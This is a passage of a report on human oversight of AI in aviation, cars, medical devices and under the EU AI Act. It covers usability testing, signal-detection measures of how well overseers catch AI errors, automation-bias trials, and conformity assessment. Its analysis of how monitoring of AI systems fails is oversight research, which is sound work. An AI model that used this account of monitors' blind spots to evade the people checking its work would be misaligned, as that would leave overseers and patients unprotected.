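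A test with 15 participants is enough to find common problems. If 1 user in 10 would make a particular error, the chance that at least one participant makes it is 79%. If only 1 in 100 would, the chance is 14%. If none of the 15 makes an error, the test supports only the claim that more than about 82% of users succeed.

The FDA uses the test to find out why errors happen, not to measure reliability. The manufacturer has to investigate every error and near miss on a critical task and ask the participants what led to it. One parent who almost presses the wrong button can lead to a redesign, even if all 15 participants complete the task. This makes better use of a small sample than a pass mark would, but a manufacturer can complete the process properly without knowing how often its users will fail.

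### Testing with outputs that vary

AI makes these tests harder because the device's output differs from case to case. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on device software with AI. It was still a draft in February 2026, according to Henry and Forton (2026), human-factors specialists at the consultancy Emergo by UL. They report that it gives fairly detailed recommendations on use-related risks, interface design, validation testing and documentation. Even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations, and a draft carries less weight, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions from the FDA.

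No team can test every output with users. In answers to questions about the draft, Emergo by UL recommends sorting outputs into categories and testing representative examples of each, as manufacturers already do with alarms. For every category, the test should show that the presentation, the information and the expected user response are clear and safe.

The advice is sensible, but the comparison with alarms can mislead because an alarm's category is visible on the screen. With the CT tool, a healthy patient and a patient whose bleed the tool has missed may both have a score of 3%. A team that sorts by what the user sees would put them in one category. It could then test only healthy patients and never find out whether a radiologist notices a missed bleed. The categories have to reflect the patient's actual condition as well as the display. For this tool, they would include at least a correct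 flag, a false flag, a correct low score, a missed bleed and a scan that the software did not analyse.

The test should also cover the doctor and the software together. In their 2021 guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts ask developers to focus on the performance of the "human-AI team". A model that finds 95% of bleeds may make a radiologist better or worse at finding them, depending on how she handles the scans it doesn't flag.

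When use errors could cause serious harm, the manufacturer normally sends the FDA a human-factors report with its application. The report describes the users, the interface, known problems with similar devices, the critical tasks and the results of the validation test, including any errors. In the EU, the usability engineering file is part of the evidence for conformity assessment.

### What each sector takes for granted

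| | Aviation | Road vehicles | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | A licensed professional | Anyone with a driving licence | A professional, a patient or a relative |
| Training | Regular, on the particular aircraft | None on the particular car | Whatever the manufacturer specifies |
| Attention | Continuous up to Level 2; on alert at 3A | Continuous up to Level 2; on request at Level 3 | As much as each task needs |
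| If she fails | A colleague may step in | At Level 3, the car stops itself | The interface may catch the error |

Of the three fields, aviation can expect the most from the individual supervisor, because an employer trains pilots, checks them and limits their working hours. CS 25.1302 assumes that the crew acts in good faith, and much of the protection against honest mistakes comes from having two pilots. EASA's method works least well when there is only one. Its example of Level 2B, where the pilot must be able to intervene in every action, is a virtual co-pilot for reduced crews. If a lone pilot loses consciousness, she cannot intervene and the AI flies without supervision.

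The manufacturer could let the AI land by itself if the pilot faints, but a system is classified by its highest level, so this might move the whole system into Level 3, for which the guidance is still a proposal. Leaving the ability out would keep the system at the lower level but provide no solution if the pilot faints, because existing procedures for a pilot who falls ill depend on the other pilot. Classifying systems by the AI's authority could thus discourage a feature that would save lives, unless EASA treats emergency functions separately.

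Road transport rules require little training of drivers and, at Level 3, no continuous attention. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre and stops, but this does not protect a driver who responds too soon. Suppose the car requests a takeover because of roadworks, and the driver looks up from her phone, seizes the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane. Under Regulation No. 157, she has taken over in good time. The car can monitor her eyes and hands but not whether she understands the situation ahead, and once she is in control, the minimum-risk manoeuvre is no longer available. A design could fade out the automation gradually or resist sudden steering, but it would then also resist a driver who is reacting to something the car has not detected.

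Medical device designers assume less of their users than designers in the other two fields do. They expect users to be tired, frightened or badly trained, and to make mistakes that the design should keep from causing harm. But a summative test typically examines people who are new to the device, in one session, when they are paying attention. The hospital is more worried about a radiologist who has used the CT tool for eight months and seen it get nearly everything right. She knows the interface thoroughly and would pass the test, but she has stopped looking closely at scans with low scores, so she may not examine a blurred scan that the tool scores at 3%.

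## What shows that overseers can do their job?

A radiologist who has stopped looking closely at scans the system scores low would still do well on most of the checks a hospital is likely to make. She has a training certificate, she can explain automation bias, and the override works when she clicks it. Langer and colleagues, in their paper on testing for compliance with Article 14, put such checks at one end of a range of tests. At the other end are experiments that measure how many of a system's errors overseers detect while supervising it for a set time, and whether they intervene correctly.

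### What a tick can show

Their sample checklist follows the article closely. It requires that somebody has made the overseer aware of her tendency to overtrust the AI, that she has had adequate training in its capacities and limits, and that there is a stop button. An auditor can get through such a list in an afternoon, and a missing item is informative, because an overseer who has no means of stopping the system can't stop it. Meeting every item is much weaker evidence that she can do her job. The list could also be extended indefinitely, for example by adding the skills she needs or the longest shift she may work, in ever more detail.

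The table shows how a team could move along the range for the safety officer's command to switch off the CT tool's reordering. Langer and colleagues describe the two ends, and the middle rows are illustrative.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor sees the stop button | The officer has a control | Whether it works |
| A tester presses it in every operating state | The list returns to order of arrival | Whether the officer can find it |
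| The officer presses it when told to | She knows where it is and what it does | Whether she would notice that she needs it |
| Faults occur unannounced while she works | How often she stops the tool when she should, and when she shouldn't | Whether she would do the same after a quiet year |

Experiments are expensive and need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one hospital may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. But a clear result can be wrong. The radiologist in the opening example clearly passes every item, so a hospital following this rule would never test her in an experiment. It seems better to base the decision to run one on how much depends on her. The hospital needs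 evidence that she catches errors if patients' safety depends on it.

Some oversight is hard to test because nobody can say which outputs were wrong. Later scans usually show whether a bleed was missed, but whether a ranking of job applicants is unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and there are several that cannot all hold at once. A team can plant obvious cases, such as two identical CVs with different names, but a recruiter who spots them has shown only that she can detect one kind of unfairness.

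### Planting errors in a night shift

A sound experiment resembles the real job in everything that affects whether people notice errors. For the CT tool, the participants should be radiologists from the hospital's night rota, including the least experienced and those who have used the tool for months. They should read the usual number of scans, with the usual interruptions, for a whole shift. The testers mix in scans that they know the tool gets wrong, chosen to match its real failures.

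The testers then need at least four measures:

- **Detection:** the share of wrong outputs that the overseer notices.
- **Correct override:** the share of wrong outputs that she replaces with the right result.
- **Needless override:** the share of correct outputs that she changes or stops.
- **Time:** how long she takes, with the slowest responses listed separately.

Suppose an overseer is tested on 40 planted errors, each affecting a different patient. She detects 32, corrects 28 of those, and makes 26 of the corrections in time to help. A report that she detected 80% of the errors would be true, but only 65% of the patients would have benefited.

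The hardest condition to meet is making errors as rare in the test as they are in real use. If the tool is wrong on 1 scan in 1,000 and the hospital reads 40 a night, the radiologists would encounter an average of one error every 25 nights. Most simulated shifts would contain no error, so the testers would need to run many nights to learn very little. Planting more errors would shorten the test, but it changes how people behave.

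### Ability and threshold

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence seems strong enough to intervene. Signal detection theory separates two things that a catch rate combines: how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and how suspicious she has to be before she acts.

Imagine that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in her. Wrong outputs arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, so wherever she sets her threshold she will miss some errors and raise some false alarms. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, testers can calculate it from two shares:

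d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs flagged by mistake)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An overseer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs has a sensitivity of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. An overseer who guesses has a sensitivity of zero.

An 80% catch rate is less reassuring when errors are rare. The table covers 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The overseer's sensitivity is 2.1 in every row, and only her threshold changes.

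| False alarms | Errors caught | Interventions | Share of interventions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | about 30,060 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 80% | 10,070 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 42% | about 1,040 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 17% | about 117 | 14% |

In the second row, she intervenes needlessly about 125 times for every error she catches. Her colleagues would complain and she would probably intervene less often, but once false alarms are down to 1%, she misses more than half of the errors. Asking her to be more careful would just move her from one row to another. To improve both columns, the team has to raise her sensitivity, for instance by showing her that a scan is blurred.

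This also explains why planting many errors distorts the test. Signal detection theory gives the threshold for intervening that minimizes the total harm from mistakes. If half of the outputs are wrong, and missing an error is as harmful as intervening needlessly, an overseer should intervene whenever the evidence from an output makes an error more likely than not. If only 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the evidence has to be 999 times stronger. People don't do this calculation, but they learn how often the machine fails, so a radiologist who meets an error every few minutes during a test has good reason to be more suspicious than she would be at work.

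Testers who report only the catch rate may mistake a change in the overseers' threshold for rejecting work for a change in their ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a clear example, although its overseers were language models. When they saw a longer record of how the work was produced, their sensitivity hardly changed, but they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* also checked whether the overseers rejected faulty work for the right reason, which they did in 98.1% of cases. This check is worth copying in tests with people, because a radiologist who distrusts everything will reject every planted error without necessarily recognizing any of them.

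Human experts can do much worse than the 80% in the example. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI that judges teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors with 10% false alarms, a sensitivity of only about 1.1. They caught 51% of the false positives but 40% of the false negatives. If the same holds for CT scans, a missed bleed would be harder to catch than a false flag, which shows the doctor where to look.

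### How many trials?

The sample sizes in the requirements for blurred scans come from a general formula. An overseer who misses a share p of errors has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching n in a row, and testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%. The table gives the exact minimum number of trials for three targets and shows how many more trials testers need if they decide beforehand to allow one miss.

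| Miss rate to rule out | Trials with no miss | Trials with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

These figures are numbers of planted errors, not outputs, and they are valid only if the trials are independent. Repeated trials with the same person are not independent, because whatever makes her miss one error tends to make her miss others.

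Suppose that nine out of ten radiologists always notice the "check by eye" mark and the tenth has learned to ignore it, so the miss rate across the whole staff is 10%. If testers show 300 marked scans to one randomly chosen radiologist, there is a 90% chance that the radiologist is attentive and gets a perfect score. The testers would then wrongly conclude that the miss rate is below 1%. If they show one marked scan to each of 29 radiologists chosen at random from a large group, the chance of a perfect score is under 5%. The 29 trials are more informative than the 300 because they test 29 people instead of one.

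Real differences between people are less extreme, so repeated trials by the same person still add some information. Statisticians often divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is how strongly one person's results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.1, 300 scans read by 20 radiologists count as about 125 independent trials, and 300 read by 5 radiologists count as about 43. A test with no misses would then support a miss rate below about 2.4% with 20 radiologists or 6.7% with 5, instead of the 1% supported by 300 independent trials. The correction is only approximate, and the testers have to take ρ from earlier studies because a test with no misses can't show how misses cluster.

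The planted errors also need to vary. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted hidden defects in the work of an AI coding agent. Participants found and fixed the defect in 75% of attempts at one task and 8% of attempts at another. Testing 299 radiologists on one blurred scan would therefore mostly measure how well they read that scan.

### Two heads and a knee

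Whether studies show that overseers can do their job depends on how much one expects of them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can be effective. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails, as in studies of takeover times in cars. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so an experiment has to measure the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together to demonstrate it.

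Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals look for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament on 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and with 14 days between the two rounds.

The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time without the AI and 96.4% with it. The AI's diagnosis was right in about 91% of the readings, so clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either alone. Specialists in sports medicine improved only slightly, from 96.5% to 98.2%, while doctors without that training improved from 79.0% to 95.5%.

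Wang and colleagues attribute 132 of the 290 errors that clinicians made with AI help to automation bias. In these cases, the clinician had been right without the AI and was wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. The resulting share, 45.5%, is the paper's best-known number. It is high partly because other errors had become rare, as the total fell from about 1,020 to 290. The AI also led clinicians from a wrong diagnosis to the right one 833 times, so the percentage doesn't mean that it did about as much harm as good.

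A different calculation from the same data is more useful for judging oversight. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of readings, compared with about 77% of the same readings without its advice. They were therefore a real but imperfect safeguard, and the AI's errors made them less reliable. When the AI was right, they rarely did harm by overruling it, ending up wrong in fewer than 1% of readings.

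Some of the 132 cases may not be automation bias. In a further 0.8% of all readings, clinicians corrected a wrong diagnosis even though the AI's advice was wrong, so people evidently change their minds between two readings for reasons other than the AI's advice. A second round without AI would have shown how often this happens. Two authors also worked for a medical AI company, although the paper does not promote medical AI.

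Wang and colleagues propose withholding the AI's diagnosis when its output falls in a middle range where it misled people more often than it corrected them. This would have affected 16 of the 200 scans. They estimate it would cut misleading cases by 41.7%, helpful corrections by 3.2% and total errors by 8.6%. They did not test this with clinicians but substituted each person's unaided reading, and they used the same data to choose the range and estimate the benefit. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues later studied a similar strategy in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (2026), out of concern that predictions can be less accurate for certain groups of patients.

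### Warnings and training are weak protection

The knee study is also relevant to the checklist item about awareness. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI when its stated confidence was low. Misleading cases were still most common in a range where the stated confidence was 25%. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, and one said that its mistakes were obvious.

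Training did not prevent the problem in a trial with physicians in Pakistan either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

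Blinded assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group's average includes the three cases in which the advice was correct. If the errors did not affect performance on those cases, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

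These physicians would have met a checklist's requirements for both awareness and training, but the trial shows that a certificate is poor evidence that its holder will catch errors. The trial does not establish that the course was useless, because it had no group without the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also had no group without AI, so we cannot tell whether the physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have done with none.

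### Support that helped, and support that only reassured

A later trial is more encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. The researchers derived these ratings from the average of three language models from different families.

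The group with these traffic-light cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be tiny or substantial. The design is attractive for engineers because, unlike general warnings, the cues direct attention to particular cases. Its weakness is that other models produce the traffic light, so an error they share would get a green light. A physician who has learned to rely on the light might then be less likely to notice that error than one who never had it.

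AI can also improve the review of documents that people submit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool that helps reviewers check whether court filings in debt cases meet certain requirements. Reviewers with the tool made 62% fewer errors on one requirement and 47% to 48% fewer on two others, and generally worked faster. Because the AI assisted the reviewers and was not itself under review, the result supports using such aids in an oversight layer but provides little evidence about whether people catch the aid's own mistakes.

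A new display can also make overseers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors in a long list of the agent's steps. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Measuring only speed and users' opinions would have made the redesign look successful.

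### Confidence is a poor gauge

Dissanayake and colleagues studied what separates people who catch an error from people who miss it. Their 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that an automatic check reported, and in two it had a silent defect that the check missed. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

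Overseers resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had caught the defect, so asking overseers whether they are sure is a nearly worthless test of their work.

Skill in the task mattered more. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that hospitals should value skill in radiology over experience with AI, at least when choosing people to judge individual scans.

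People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of this difference may be the time needed to repair the code. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A monitoring system that rewards clicks and keystrokes would therefore favour people who missed the defect. Heart and breathing data from a smartwatch did not distinguish success from failure.

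One result shows that people can improve. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really performed. They resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, though practice may account for some of the increase. Overseers in real jobs often never learn which errors they missed, and giving them this information takes little effort.

### From the laboratory to a quiet night

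*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The experiments above are open to this criticism. Clinicians in the knee study took about half an hour on average to read 200 scans with AI help, looked for only one injury and had no patients to examine. In Pakistan, three out of six recommendations to the flawed-advice group were wrong, and in the programming study the agent's code was defective in four out of six tasks.

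Some of these conditions make people look worse than they are. Participants work with an unfamiliar screen, cannot ask a colleague, and harm nobody if they are careless. But for a long, uneventful shift, the more important differences make people look better than they are. Errors in the experiments are frequent, sessions are short, and participants know they are being studied. Gaube and colleagues describe people as poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring because they have trouble sustaining vigilance. An afternoon in a laboratory cannot reproduce the dozens of trips that the operator in the Tempe crash had already made on the same route.

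The programming study offers weak evidence that attention may fade quickly. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Because several tasks came from the same participant, Dissanayake and colleagues compared the results person by person, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The 11 tasks came from just six people, so the result is too weak to base a design on. But if a single success is enough to make people less attentive, a radiologist who has seen the tool get hundreds of scans right in a row is at much greater risk of missing an error.

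Comparisons from experiments probably carry over to real work better than absolute figures do. If radiologists catch more errors with a "check by eye" mark than without it, the mark may well help at work too, because the artificial setting affected both groups. The advantage can still shrink as people get used to the mark. An 80% catch rate from the same experiment should not go into a risk calculation as if it were the catch rate at work.

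A hospital can measure performance on real shifts by planting errors in real work. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The hospital could insert an old scan with a known bleed under an invented name and give it a low score. At 40 scans a night and one planted scan in 200, it would collect 59 trials in about ten months, covering everyone on the rota and the hours when they are tired. The hospital would also notice if their skill declined over the years.

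A planted scan takes a radiologist's time and may delay a real patient's scan. The software should identify it as a test as soon as she has judged it, and remove it if she has not opened it by a deadline. If the hospital suspends planting on busy nights to protect patients, it learns nothing about the nights when she is most likely to miss something. Planting one scan in 200 is also five times the tool's assumed error rate of 1 in 1,000, so it may keep her more alert than the tool's own failures would. The results may then overstate how well she would do without planted scans, but the added alertness benefits patients, and a hospital might reasonably keep planting scans for that reason alone.

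## What do certification bodies examine, and what can they not establish?

A hospital can plant test scans among its radiologists' work only after it has bought the CT tool. Conformity assessment happens earlier, before the tool goes on the market, when the provider may have no customers. The assessor examines the product, its documents and the provider's own tests, but the people who will oversee the tool may not have been hired yet.

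### Who does the examining

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the AI Act, providers assess themselves. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, including Article 14, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. No outsider has to read the documentation unless an authority later asks for it.

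Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It may ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. The tests it asks for can cover more than the model, so it could in principle demand a study with radiologists.

Products that already need approval under another EU law follow that law's procedure. The table shows the routes after the July 2026 amendment.

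| System | Route | Who examines the oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | Internal control | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Internal control if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I | The product law's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body for that product law |
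| Machinery, aircraft, road vehicles and other products in Section B of Annex I | The product law's procedure alone | Whoever that law names |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Common specifications are rules that the Commission can adopt when no suitable standard exists.

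The July amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the route for Section A products such as the CT tool. A notified body for medical devices may now also assess compliance with the AI Act's requirements if authorities have checked its independence and competence in AI. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules start to apply to these products. A product that is also listed in Annex III follows the route in its product law.

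Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under the amendment, this option is available only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight. Under the same article, manufacturers do not have to involve a third party merely because a product contains high-risk AI. The two rules are hard to reconcile for now, because a manufacturer cannot use the option without a standard or common specification that covers oversight.

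If a provider builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is usually responsible for that assessment. A notified body does the work on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays.

Some systems will not go through any of these routes. According to the amendment's recitals, if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the rules apply, it may keep selling identical units afterwards without further certification. A hospital could therefore buy a new CT tool in 2029 that nobody has assessed under Article 14.

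### The supervisor of a driverless forklift

Machinery law is unusually specific about supervision. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, has a requirement for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a forklift that drives itself around a warehouse and ensures its own essential safety functions. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function. The regulation defines this as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. In outline, it requires the following:

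- The supervisor can start or stop the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state, but cannot do anything else with it.
- These commands are available only while she can see the area where the machine travels and works, directly or through cameras, and while its protective devices are operational.
- The information she receives gives her a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and alerts her to present or impending dangers that need her intervention.
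- The machine cannot operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

An examiner can test much of this on one forklift in an afternoon by unplugging a camera, switching off the supervisory function or putting a dummy in the aisle. If the camera picture fails, the supervisor can no longer rely on her own commands, so a careful designer would make the forklift stop by itself.

The last requirement protects people less than it seems to, because the supervisory function can be active while the supervisor is away. The regulation defines the surveillance as non-permanent, so it does not require her to watch all the time, and an alert has to bring her back. The time test for overseers then starts with the alert. The examiner needs to know how long she takes to return to the screen and understand what she sees, but the machine's specification does not contain that figure.

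Before July, a forklift that used a trained model to detect people could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. The amendment ended this overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B. The matching requirements in machinery law are due by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the rule on the supervisory function starts to apply.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by a French body that works on occupational risks, says that a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment for the machine and its AI component, though the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, a manufacturer may show that its high-risk AI meets the machinery requirements by relying on harmonised standards or common specifications under the AI Act, once these exist.

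The transfer may leave a gap in deployers' obligations. The Commission has to carry over the requirements for high-risk systems and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. It does not have to carry over Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent overseers. Employers still have to train workers under general workplace safety law, but that law was not written for people who supervise AI-based systems.

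The Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment for safety functions based on machine learning if their behaviour evolves fully or partly by itself. A forklift manufacturer might argue that its person detector stopped learning before sale and so does not evolve. If that argument succeeds, the forklift might not need a third-party assessment. It might also be exempt from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, because the Act treats the AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs such an assessment.

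### Oversight in the technical file

Whoever does the assessment will spend most of the time on the technical documentation. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), by a German electrotechnical association that also sells consulting on the subject, describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk and quality management. An examiner should therefore find oversight covered in several documents. The table gives examples for the CT tool.

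| Document | What it should contain | What an examiner can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management records | The hazard of a patient waiting too long, the design changes and protective devices considered, and the residual risk | Whether the team relied on a person only after trying safer measures |
| Assessment of oversight measures (Annex IV, point 2(e)) | The measures the tool needs, including those that help doctors interpret its scores | Whether every hazard that depends on a person has a measure |
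| Test reports | Results for the blur mark, the pages and the simulated night shifts | Whether the results meet criteria that the team set beforehand |
| Instructions for use | What the hospital must do, and the staff and skills it needs | Whether a real hospital could follow them |
| Post-market monitoring plan | How the provider will learn about missed bleeds and late responses | Whether anyone would notice if oversight failed after the sale |

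Point 2(e) of Annex IV requires an assessment of the oversight measures "needed" under Article 14. A provider can meet this requirement by explaining why the tool needs a blur mark and a second radiologist, without showing that any radiologist has ever reacted to the mark. Annex IV also requires test reports and the metrics used to measure compliance. A study with overseers would belong there, but Annex IV does not explicitly require one.

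Examiners often learn more from comparing the documents than from reading each one separately. For example, the risk calculation may assume that radiologists open at least 95% of marked scans in time, while the test report describes 29 successes out of 29, which is only enough to support a rate of at least 90%. Or the test may have taken place with two radiologists on duty, while the instructions don't mention a second one. An examiner can find both faults from the documents alone.

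Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, may submit the documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. If the form reduces point 2(e) to a box for listing measures, the documentation will contain fewer contradictions for examiners to find.

### Two unfinished standards

EN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, is meant to become the harmonised standard for Article 14. In February 2026 VDE described it as under development. A provider that wants to use the standard can check whether the Official Journal lists its reference, because publication by the standards bodies does not create the presumption of conformity.

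According to VDE, the standard will cover how oversight relates to risk management, how to build it into the system, what deployers have to implement, special rules for remote biometric identification, and what the instructions for use must contain, including the competence that overseers need. This would help an examiner decide whether a file is complete. VDE's outline does not mention studies with overseers or a minimum share of errors that they must catch. If the final text contains neither, a provider could follow the standard, benefit from the presumption of conformity, and still not know how well overseers supervise its product.

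ISO/IEC 42105, the planned international counterpart, gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025, so a team should check its stage in ISO's catalogue before citing it. It recommends practices but does not require them, and it creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If no oversight standard or common specification is available on 2 December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. A maker of hiring software will still assess its own product, and will have to decide without a standard what "effectively" means in Article 14.

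### What assessors can use in the meantime

Several organisations have written aids for this work. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI agency, developed a legally non-binding guideline with companies in a regulatory pilot. The guideline goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and ends with 32 items to document. It assigns 20 of them to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one to both.

The list is less useful for judging oversight than its length suggests. The first 24 items cover either the Act's other requirements, such as data governance and cybersecurity, or manuals for the screens people use to monitor the system. Only the last eight cover who governs the system, how autonomous it is and how to interrupt it.

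One of those eight concerns what AESIA calls a forced error mode, a function that deliberately produces wrong outputs. The provider builds it in, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether people notice the errors. In one of AESIA's examples, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to recognise the error and enter the right dose. AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because a planted error in real use might cause harm. Testing this way is safer than planting scans in a night shift, but people know that they are in a test. The corresponding item in the list of documents covers a manual that describes the function, but not the test results.

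AESIA's terms could also mislead an assessor. Unlike most engineers, AESIA uses "human on the loop" to mean review after an action has taken effect. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, and its example is an insulin pump for which a doctor approves each dose. An assessor who took this example literally would have to reject an automated pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes, unless a doctor approved all 288 adjustments a day.

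The assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a sister institute of Fraunhofer IOSB, treats autonomy and control as one of six dimensions of trustworthy AI. The developer first estimates how much harm could follow if people lost control of the application or relied on it too much. If the need for protection is low, the developer justifies that rating and does little more. Otherwise, the developer examines how the application divides tasks between people and the machine, whether users and affected people have the information and abilities they need, and how these might change over time. For each of these risks, the developer sets objectives and criteria, measurable where possible, then describes its measures and argues that they are enough.

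This suits oversight better than a fixed list because the demands grow with the risk, and a developer can set a target such as "radiologists open 95% of marked scans within 10 minutes". But the developer also writes the criteria for its own assessment, so the assessor needs to know enough to see that 95% may be far too low for a hazard with no fallback.

The third aid, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, appeared in December 2025 and maps the law's requirements to verification activities. It labels each activity as either a control (a check of processes, documents or safeguards) or a test (an empirical evaluation of how something behaves). All seven activities under human agency and oversight are controls, while five of the seven under technical robustness are tests, including stress tests and red-team attacks.

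Four of the seven checks cover whether an operator can take control, whether operators can supervise, whether the organisation has defined its oversight, and whether there are audit trails. The other three concern the choices of ordinary users: informed consent, user preferences, and a way to opt in or out. These are included because the paper groups the law under older ethical principles, one of which combines oversight with personal autonomy. None of the seven covers automation bias, which Article 14 names.

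The paper does not present its mapping as exhaustive and treats controls and tests as complementary, so an assessor can add tests, and manual override is the obvious place to start. Assessing whether operators can supervise would require an experiment with operators, but the mapping labels operator supervision a control, so an assessor can settle the question by reading a job description.

### Eight requirements out of twelve

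A September 2026 analysis by Schnitzer and colleagues suggests that document review is a particularly poor fit for Article 14. They count 12 requirements in the article and classify eight as directly addressing AI-specific risks, four as process requirements, and none as mainly about documentation. Across Articles 9 to 15, they place only 31% of requirements in the first group, including none from Article 9, on risk management.

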